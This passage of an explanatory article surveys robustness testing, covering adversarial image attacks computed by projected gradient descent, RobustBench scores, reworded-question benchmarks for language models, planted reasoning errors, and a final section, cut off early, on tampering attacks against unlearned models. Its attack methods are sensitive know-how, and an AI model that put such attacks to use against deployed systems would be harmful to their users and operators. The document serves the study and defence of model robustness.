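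Tests of one or two alterations would miss a failure that appears only when three coincide, the same problem as with critical neurons. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running a few of the larger combinations as a check. Some combinations also make an image unrecognisable, so an error on such an image should not count against the network. Arif and colleagues add that the method does not apply to adversarial examples, which have no fixed list of alterations and severities.

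### How to compute an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an image with a slight change, found by a search, that makes the network get it wrong. Researchers had studied attacks on machine learning since 2004, but Ford and colleagues trace the interest in these tiny changes to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and others.

Suppose a network $f$ receives an image $x$ with the true label $y$. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the network's loss $L$ as large as possible, where a large loss means that the network gives the true label a low probability:

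$$\max_{\delta}\; L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,y\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The symbol $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single number in the image. When colour values range from 0 to 1, the limit $\varepsilon$ is commonly 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Some tests instead limit the overall length of the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots}$.

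Without a limit on the size of the change, the search could turn one object into another. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, saw this happen with photographs of house numbers. As they allowed larger changes, the altered images came to resemble the attack's target digit. By then accuracy against the original labels was zero, but this no longer indicated a fault in the network, because it was reading the new digits correctly.

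The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for every number in the image whether raising or lowering it would make the loss larger. The attacker moves each number a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, cuts back any total change that exceeds the limit, and repeats:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\bigl(\delta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\bigr)$$

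In their robustness tests, Ford and colleagues used 100 steps of size $\varepsilon/25$. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's weights.

An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a network's accuracy may fall under a stronger attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares 100-step PGD with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the same limit of 4/255. One network scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Another scored 46.0% and 43.1%, so the two networks' ranking reversed under the stronger attack.

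### The RobustBench leaders

*RobustBench* scores networks with AutoAttack and accepts results from outside researchers who find a better attack. The table shows its highest-scoring networks in May 2026. An "ordinary" network is one not trained to resist attacks.

| Images and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best under attack | 93.7% | 73.7% |
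| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best defended network on clean images | 95.2% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best under attack | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best defended network on clean images | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary | 76.5% | 0.0% |

The main defence on the leaderboard is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. The defended networks that are most accurate on unaltered images combine a robust network with an ordinary one.

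The ordinary networks in the table are smaller and older designs than the defended ones, which may be why the defended networks appear to lose little or no accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended networks with ordinary ones of the same design. On ImageNet, the 30 defended networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

Bunzel lists one CIFAR-10 network at 75.3% accuracy under attack, which would put it first. RobustBench's table lists the same network at 73.1%, perhaps because RobustBench tries to report the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. Bunzel also noted in July that the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so better defences may exist that nobody has submitted.

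### Why a chosen change can be so much smaller than a random one

A linear classifier shows why random noise and a deliberate search give such different results. It computes the score $s = w\cdot x + b$ and chooses one label if $s$ is positive and the other if $s$ is negative. A change $\delta$ to the image moves the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $w$. To flip the answer, this has to cancel $s$. The most efficient change points straight along $w$ or straight against it, where $\cos\theta$ is 1 or −1, so the smallest change that flips the answer has length

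$$\lVert\delta\rVert_{\min} = \frac{|s|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A random direction is nearly at right angles to $w$ when the image contains many numbers. The reason is that the squares of the $n$ coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$. The coordinate along $w$, which equals $\cos\theta$, is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. To move the score as far, a random change has to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times longer:

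$$\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{random}} \approx \sqrt{n}\,\frac{|s|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so the factor is about 388. Even at that length, a random change flips the answer only about 16% of the time, because half of all random directions move the score away from the point where the answer flips, and many of the others don't move it far enough.

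The same factor appears when the limit applies to each number separately. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and the attacker may change each of the 150,528 numbers by 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the small effects add up and move the score by 15, whereas changes with random signs mostly cancel and typically move it by 0.04.

Ford and colleagues express the relationship in terms of error rates. If Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ makes a linear classifier wrong with probability $\mu$, the nearest error is at a distance of

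$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, noise of that strength has a typical length of 5.54. A tester who saw the network get 99% of noisy copies right would be looking at changes 24 times longer than the one an attacker needs.

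### Where real networks depart from the linear case

Ford and colleagues found that the formula for linear models also describes many neural networks well, even though the networks are not linear. For each test image, they found the noise strength that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction for most images.

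For individual images, the formula's prediction can be far from the distance found by search. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error of a particular kind at a distance of 0.081, but the nearest one the search found was at 0.159. For one ImageNet photograph, the formula predicted 0.246, and the search found an error at 0.189.

Adversarial training caused the largest departures from the linear picture. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise predicted. An adversarially trained digit classifier became more robust to small chosen changes without improving in noise, so the linear picture fails for this network.

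The factor of 388 also applies only to noise that alters every number independently. Fog changes neighbouring pixels together, and a change of contrast shifts all the pixels together. These corruptions are far from random directions, so the derivation does not predict how much harm they do.

Galloway and colleagues' damage curves show the gap between random and worst-case changes for a small network that read house numbers. Its accuracy stayed nearly flat under Gaussian noise until the noise was very strong, but fell much sooner under changes found by a search. A version trained with weight decay, which discourages large weights, started at 90% accuracy instead of 94% but lost accuracy more gradually under attack.

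### Whether random and worst-case errors are one problem

Ford and colleagues argue that researchers who study noise and those who study attacks are working on essentially the same problem. A network makes errors in some region of the space of possible images. Testing with noise estimates what fraction of an image's noisy copies fall in that region, while an attack measures how close the region comes to the original image. In a space with thousands of dimensions, if even a small fraction of the noisy copies fall in the region, it will usually lie close to the original, so adversarial examples need no special explanation.

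Part of this argument is a theorem that holds for any classifier. If Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ around an image produces an error rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The theorem does not cover the original image, for which Ford and colleagues rely on their measurements.

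Their training experiments also support the link. Adversarial training improved average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and training on noisy images moderately improved accuracy under attack. Several published defences that later failed against better attacks had also not improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

But the gains did not extend to every corruption. Under the most severe change of contrast, Ford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 85.7% and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. Croce and colleagues report a similar reversal under the most severe fog, where an ordinary network scored 74.4% and three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. They cite an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is roughly that training against fine changes to pixels makes a network rely more on coarse patterns, and fog and low contrast disturb those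 patterns.

RobustBench's averages over all the corruptions give a mixed picture:

| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 88.7% | 80.1% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.7% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 68.6% | 36.1% | 38.1% |

The adversarially trained network did better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but worse on corrupted ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet, both networks kept just over half of their clean accuracy under corruption, so much of the shortfall comes from the adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy. Their resistance to attack differed far more, at 38% for the adversarially trained network and zero for the other. The networks in each pair also differ in design, so training may not explain all of the differences.

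A defence can also improve robustness to random corruption without withstanding attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already defeated. On small versions of ImageNet photographs, it still made a network change its answer about 40% less often under slight noise, blur and movement. Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences on corrupted images, but this defence could have passed such a test and still failed against an attacker.

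Ford and colleagues seem right that errors in Gaussian noise and nearby adversarial examples have a common cause, but a network that scores well in noise can still be vulnerable to attack. One of RobustBench's limits for CIFAR-10 is a change with a total length of 0.5. By the theorem, more than half of an image's noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ can be free of errors within that distance only if the network misclassifies at most about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. Confirming such a low error rate would take millions of noisy copies of every image, and there could still be an error close to the original.

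## Slightly reworded questions for language models

Testers take a question that a language model has answered, change a detail such as a name or the order of the answer options, and ask it again. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical design, with 677 pairs of questions based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 341 pairs, the second version has different names, and in 336 the numbers are in a different format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The test counts flips, which are questions the model gets right in the original version and wrong in the altered one. Counting flips in only one direction can exaggerate the harm from the changes, because a model that makes occasional mistakes will also get some altered questions right after getting the originals wrong.

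### Alterations that keep the answer and alterations that change it

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example in which adding an irrelevant sentence to an age problem led a language model to a wrong answer. In the problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father, which doesn't change the answer.

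Other alterations change the correct answer. If the problem is changed so that Claire will be 30 in two years, Jessica is 34, but a model that has memorised the original may still answer 24. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rewrites multiple-choice questions as little as possible so that a different option becomes correct. Such tests can expose contamination, which means that a model's training text included the test questions, so it may have memorised the answers. Changing the numbers is a good test of memorisation, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes, but it also changes the mathematical problem, which may become harder.

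Altered questions need checking, because a tester who wrongly assumes the correct answer has changed will mark right answers as wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers asked six language models to change medical cases just enough to change the correct answer. Of 900 attempts, 672 failed, including 385 in which the correct answer stayed the same.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, published in October 2024 by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They set a range for each variable, along with conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer, and generated 50 versions of each question. Of the 25 models given all 5,000 versions, 22 had a lower average score on these than on the original 100 questions. Changing only the names affected scores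 less than changing the numbers.

Another variant adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
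|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot genuinely reason and instead imitate solutions from their training data. The results with the irrelevant clause support this much more strongly than the results with new names and numbers. The clause caused large losses in every model in the table, while new names and numbers lowered most scores by only a few points.

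### How large a drop has to be

If a model answers a share $p$ of $N$ independent questions correctly, chance typically moves its score by one standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

At 90% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is 3 percentage points. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will often score 87% or 93%, so a 2-point drop could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 3,600 questions.

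Comparing each question with its own altered version makes the test more sensitive, because only the questions whose result changes matter. But on a 100-question benchmark, just two questions going from right to wrong can cause a 2-point drop. If the alteration has no effect and each change is equally likely to go either way, two changes will go in the same direction half the time. The probability that all changes go in the same direction falls below 5% only when there are at least six ($2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 3\%$).

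In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and two colleagues checked the published GSM-Symbolic scores. With new names and numbers, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse than on the original questions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful because Apple's table gives the basic and instruction-following versions of Gemma-7b the same average on the altered questions, although their original scores differ by 17 points. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share an average, which suggests copying errors. Testing groups of models together gave weak evidence of a general decline. The loss from the irrelevant clause, however, was significant in every model.

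The Apple researchers also found it striking that a model's score varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. Chance alone would produce at least that much variation. At Gemma2-9b's average accuracy of 79%, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points, and the standard deviation of its scores was 3.0. The formula also gives more variation as accuracy falls towards 50%, so the wider spread on harder questions isn't evidence that pattern matching is failing.

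In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that someone who understands a question will answer it correctly whatever names it uses, so chance should not affect the results. They conceded that the differences were not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their argument is reasonable for changed names, but when the numbers change, someone who understands the question can still make an arithmetic mistake.

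The new numbers also tended to be larger. In one template, the total number of toys could be from 100 to 500, while the original question had 62. Ivanova's group estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three of that question's calculations correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall 5.9-point drop on the benchmark, but it comes from a single template.

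Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a significant effect in eight. In four of those, the effect was no longer significant after allowing for the larger numbers. The causes seemed to differ between models. In phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculations, which suggests it was weak at arithmetic. In gemma-2b, the effect disappeared when the model first had to list the quantities in the question, so the model may have been losing track of them.

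Długosz and colleagues could explain the lower scores of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B on altered questions only by reliance on learned patterns. Apple's figures support this conclusion for Gemma. The instruction-following version of gemma-2-9b wrote 98.9% of its equations correctly on the original questions and 98.3% on the altered ones. If each answer took four equations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 8.

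### Three explanations for a drop

A drop in score too large to be chance could have several causes. The model may have memorised the published questions, or it may apply familiar calculations without checking that they fit. The alteration may also have distracted the model or made the question unclear, as it might for a person. The table lists evidence that would distinguish these explanations.

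| Explanation | If testers alter a question that was never published | Typical wrong answer | If people remove unclear alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions | No drop | The answer to the original question | Drop remains |
| Shallow pattern matching | Drop | The result of a familiar but unsuitable calculation | Drop remains |
| Distraction or ambiguity | Drop | One that some people also give | Drop shrinks or disappears |

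In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested the third explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was then a frontier model. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy fell about as much on these as in the original study. However, GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the added clauses as truly irrelevant. On those questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For example, GPT-5.5 accepted a clause stating that some of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which changes no count. It rejected a clause giving last month's sale price, which could leave a reader unsure which price to use.

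This is good but not conclusive evidence that much of the loss came from ambiguous questions. Because a language model did the filtering, it may have removed clauses that mislead language models but not people. When Opus did the filtering instead, it kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, and the losses were again indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would be a better check. The sample is also small. At 97% accuracy on 117 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a loss of a few points could go unnoticed.

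Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error from 2024. One question was about what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. It seems to have applied a familiar calculation where it didn't belong. But some models did no better after seeing eight correctly worked versions of the same question without the extra clause. As Ivanova's group pointed out, a model good at matching patterns should have benefited from them.

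### Contradictions in competition problems

By 2026, researchers were also testing models on much harder mathematics. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, entrants use a model's internal activity to try to predict whether a model that answers a problem correctly will still be correct after the problem is altered. The organisers reworded problems, renamed things in them, and added typos and distractions. Experts also added premises that contradicted the rest of a problem, so the correct response was that the problem had no solution.

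Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, measured how often different alterations reduced accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. On olympiad problems, the contradictory premise did so in 43% of cases across eight systems, while superficial changes did so in at most 10%. These estimates are based on only seven problems. On the easier MATH collection, however, one category of superficial rewrite, called "domain", reduced a DeepSeek model's accuracy by at least 25 points on 86% of the problems it had solved.

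Ishraq and colleagues also gave two small open models up to 164 competition problems containing human-verified contradictions. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. Qwen3.5-4B used up its 16,000-token limit in 79% of attempts instead of reporting that the problem had no solution.

A model may repeat the original answer because it memorised it or because it missed the new premise. Ishraq and colleagues estimated how familiar each problem was to Qwen from how well the model predicted the problem's text. Qwen detected contradictions less often in more familiar problems, with a rank correlation of 0.256 between unfamiliarity and detection. Among problems of similar length, the correlation fell to 0.142 and could not be distinguished from zero, so this is only weak evidence for memorisation.

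### Medical questions

With multiple-choice questions, testers can also check for memorisation by removing the answer that the model may remember. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. They replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now correct in 68 of them. On those 68, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama-3.3-70B.

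Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that reasons should not lose accuracy, since the medicine is the same. But the altered question is harder, because the model has to rule out every option instead of just recognising the best one. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports parallel patterns in people and models on such questions, which is further evidence for a less damning explanation than recitation. In that study, adding "All of the above" hardly changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of 0.990 between their scores before and after. For "None of the above", the correlation was 0.869.

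Newer models have the same weakness. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, then the leading model, on real clinical cases from a medical journal, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above". With three wrong options remaining, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" only about half the time. When the replacement was "I don't know", it chose that option in 25% of cases, and when it was "I need assistance", in 20%.

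Guo and colleagues treat these as three ways of refusing a wrong answer, but the three don't mean the same thing. "I don't know" would be a strange choice for a model that has ruled out all the other options. Some questions may also have had another defensible answer after the correct one was removed. Bedi's clinician confirmed only about two thirds of the altered MedQA questions, and a similar problem here would make GPT-5.2 look worse than it is.

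Changes to the format can also reduce accuracy. Asking GPT-5.2 to reason step by step before answering reduced its accuracy by 10 to 13% on the three sets of questions that Guo and colleagues used. In *Green Shielding* (2026), hiding the answer options reduced GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA, partly because the options contain information and allow guessing.

Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question preserves all the information. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) argues that memorised answers should not change when the options move, which is true if the model has memorised the answer's text. A model that has memorised only the letter B will fail when the correct answer moves to A. A model can also fail because it is biased towards one position. A medical model in that study chose option A for 45.9% of the questions, although A was correct for 32.2%.

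Sometimes a test reveals a problem because the score doesn't fall enough. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Microsoft researchers removed the images from medical questions that depended on them, and leading models, including GPT-5, often still chose the right answer. The models must have got these answers from the remaining text, from memory or by guessing. Trivial changes to the prompt also altered the models' answers.

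Irrelevant sentences do the most harm when a model is already uncertain. *EXCISE* (2026) added to each MedQA question a sentence favouring one wrong option. Answers flipped most often when the model's original scores for that option and the correct one were close. This is consistent with ordinary distraction, and compression also mostly flips answers that had a small lead. Selecting which wrong option to favour, instead of choosing one at random, lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points, and selecting the wording lowered it by a similar amount again.

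A persistent search for changes that cause errors does far more damage, as adversarial examples do with images. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) let an automated attacker adapt its changes over up to five rounds. It turned about 94% of the 2025-era models' correct answers into wrong ones.

### Errors planted in written reasoning

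Language models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and testers can alter that text instead of the question. In March 2026, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to GSM8K problems and had them finish the solutions. They compared the models' accuracy after correct steps with their accuracy after five kinds of altered steps, using 100 problems for each kind:

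- **Arithmetic error:** one calculation has a wrong result.
- **Changed units:** a correct result appears in other units, such as seconds instead of minutes.
- **False claim:** a sentence says that the problem's author believes a wrong equation.
- **Skipped steps:** the solution jumps ahead and asks for the answer.
- **Extra steps:** unnecessary remarks interrupt the solution.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven of the models and the average for all 13.

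| Model | Arithmetic error | Changed units | False claim | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 | −4 | 0 | +1 |
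| Average of 13 models | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

Arithmetic errors lowered the two smallest models' scores by 50 to 60 points, but large models lost much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained one point, which is well within chance. GPT-5.2's fall from 99% to 92% is more than twice the standard error of the difference (2.9 points, treating the two runs as independent), so it is probably real. Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted lines relating robustness to model size, and the line for arithmetic errors was the steepest. But companies don't publish the sizes of many of these models, so the slopes depend partly on estimated sizes.

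The models' written answers show different responses to planted errors. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and receives 42 more, and the planted step gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash identified the planted error as a typo, recalculated the amount and got the right answer. Mistral Large began to check its work after the same error and also answered correctly, but without identifying the error.

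A false claim could lead to a wrong answer even when the model didn't accept the claim. One planted sentence said that the author of an exercise problem thought 40 + 5 was 4. Ministral 8B did not use this equation, but it reinterpreted the whole problem and answered 60 instead of 45.

The results for changed units are the hardest to interpret. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of the questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit. A model that gives the correct time in seconds may therefore be marked wrong. The arithmetic test has a milder form of this problem. A model that has to finish a given solution may treat the earlier steps as part of its instructions, so its score depends both on whether it checks those steps and on whether it could solve the problem alone.

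## What these tests say about robustness to adversaries

For any single input, damaging a model's weights can have the same effect as altering the input, so a test of one may reveal something about the other. In experiments it sometimes does, mainly when the tester chooses the damage deliberately.

### Turning an input change into a weight change

Let $W$ be the matrix of weights in a network's first layer and $x$ an input, so the layer starts by computing $Wx$. An attacker changes the input by $d$. A tester could get the same result by leaving the input alone and adding $W d\,x^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ to the weights, because $x^{\top}x = \lVert x\rVert^2$:

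$$\left(W + \frac{W d\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x = Wx + W d\,\frac{x^{\top}x}{\lVert x\rVert^2} = W(x+d)$$

If the input enters the network only through this layer, every later layer receives the same numbers. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) uses this as a step in a proof and notes that no smaller weight change would have the same effect.

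For example, a neuron with weights (2, 1) and input (3, 4) computes 10. Raising the first input by 0.5 gives 11, and so does changing the weights to (2.12, 1.16). But on the input (4, −3), the new weights give 5, the same as the old ones, while an attacker could still raise the first number by 0.5 and get 6. Because an attacker can pick a new $d$ for each input, while a weight change is the same for all of them, a network can do well on average after any small weight change and still be easy to fool on every individual input.

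Conversely, an attacker often can't imitate a weight change $V$ by altering the input $x$, because no input change $d$ satisfies $Wd = Vx$. If a layer of 1,000 neurons takes a 784-pixel image as input, the possible values of $Wd$ fill at most 784 of 1,000 dimensions, so almost no random weight change has an exact match. Even when a match exists, it may be large enough to be noticed. Users of a language model have even less freedom, because they can only choose whole tokens.

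Ma and Ying also derived a bound from the same multiplication. If $f$ is the network's output, then

$$\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert \le \frac{\lVert W\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\lVert\nabla_W f\rVert,$$

where the two gradients measure how fast the output changes with the input and with the first-layer weights, and $\lVert W\rVert$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a list of numbers. An output that barely responds to small weight changes must also barely respond to small changes in that input, unless $W$ is very large or $x$ very small. In networks that Ma and Ying trained on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, the two sensitivities rose and fell together.

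It is hard to prove a network robust by examining only its weights, partly because different weights can compute the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the sensitivity to each layer's weights without changing any answer. Ma and Ying argue that ordinary training doesn't produce such lopsided networks. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves a similar bound that treats equivalent sets of weights as one.

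Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a more serious error in a published robustness certificate, a formula that is supposed to give an upper limit on how much a small input change can raise the loss. The certificate relied on flatness, meaning that the loss rises little when the weights change. Opazo's counterexample is a tiny classifier trained on three copies of one input, two with one label and one with the other. Its average loss is lowest when it gives the majority label a probability of two thirds, but only because the three examples pull the weights in opposite directions and cancel out. At that minimum, changing the input of one majority example from 1 to 0.99 raises that example's loss by over 210 times what the certificate allows.

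The certificate had relied on the assumption that a minimum of the average loss is also a minimum for each example, but an attacker works on one example at a time. Opazo also tested five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that limits calculated from flatness alone allowed too large a rise in loss for 24% of the network-image pairs. However, these tests changed the networks' internal activity, not the pixels.

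### Failing neurons and sensitivity to the input

Neuron deletion has a similar link to input changes. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin (2019), in *Fatal Brain Damage*, start from the observation that a neuron failing in one layer is a faulty input to the layers after it. Suppose each input $x_i$ to that later part of the network fails independently, with a small probability $p$, and becomes zero. In wide layers, the resulting error $\Delta$ in the output $y$ has a variance of about

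$$\text{Var}(\Delta) \approx p\sum_i x_i^2\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

The same derivatives limit how far an attacker can move the output. An attacker who can change only $x_i$, by at most $\delta$, can move the output by at most about $\delta\,\lvert\partial y/\partial x_i\rvert$. A network with small derivatives therefore tolerates both a failing neuron and an attack on a single number.

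El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover only one failing neuron or one altered number, which is a severe restriction because adversarial examples usually alter thousands of numbers at once. A network could pass every single-deletion test and still fail against small coordinated changes. For example, if 10,000 neurons each send a 1 to the next layer, and the output moves by 0.1 for each unit of change in any of them, then losing one neuron moves the output by 0.1. An attacker who changes one neuron's signal by 0.01 moves the output by only 0.001, but one who changes all 10,000 by 0.01, each in the harmful direction, moves it by 10.

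Their experiments tested the predictions about failing neurons on networks with about 50 to 100 neurons. The formula ranked networks trained with different amounts of dropout in nearly the right order of resilience. They relied on theory and earlier work for the connection to attacks. In one line of that work, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) defends networks by penalising large derivatives during training. It also reports that adversarial training makes the derivatives smaller on attacked images, although it isn't designed to.

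Galloway and colleagues were less hopeful, concluding that modern networks may tolerate some internal faults but need much more careful design to tolerate faulty inputs. The image results support this conclusion. ImageNet classifiers can keep working after losing many of the connections in their upper layers, but ordinary ones get no images right under attack.

### Training against the worst weight change

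Adversarial training has a weakness of its own, which is that the resistance it produces often doesn't carry over to new images. An 18-layer network trained this way on CIFAR-10 classified 84% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43% of attacked test images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, noticed that this gap was smaller in networks whose loss on attacked images rose slowly as the weights changed. They therefore attacked the weights as well as the images during training:

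$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{d_i}\;L\bigl(f_{w+v}(x_i+d_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

The method changes each image $x_i$ by its own $d_i$ but uses the same weight change $v$ for all of them. At each step, it finds a harmful change to every image in a batch, then a small weight change that raises the average loss on the altered images. It computes the training update with the damaged weights, applies it and then removes the damage. This adds about 8% to the training time.

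The 18-layer network's accuracy under attack rose from 52.8% to 55.4% at its best point in training, and from 44.4% to 54.7% at the end. Much of the benefit therefore came from reducing the decline in robustness late in training. On larger networks, accuracy against AutoAttack, a stronger attack, rose by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the kind of adversarial training.

Wu and colleagues also tried random weight changes. These clearly raised the loss only when they were about as large as the weights, whereas a change chosen to raise the loss did so at 0.5% of that size. Similarly, a random change to an image has to be hundreds of times larger than a chosen one to have the same effect. Training with random weight changes hardly improved robustness, and strong random changes reduced it.

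*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) casts doubt on whether the method makes networks more resistant to the worst weight changes, and measures resistance to both random and worst-case changes. According to the paper, flatness measured on unaltered images also cannot be expected to track adversarial robustness, so the tester has to attack the images while changing the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the method was ineffective when applied directly to networks that process graphs, but that a modified version improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs.

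### Sixty-five models trained to forget

The most direct test of whether internal attacks predict input attacks comes from language models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct lose its knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm, a process developers call unlearning. They saved eight versions of the model from each of eight unlearning methods and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

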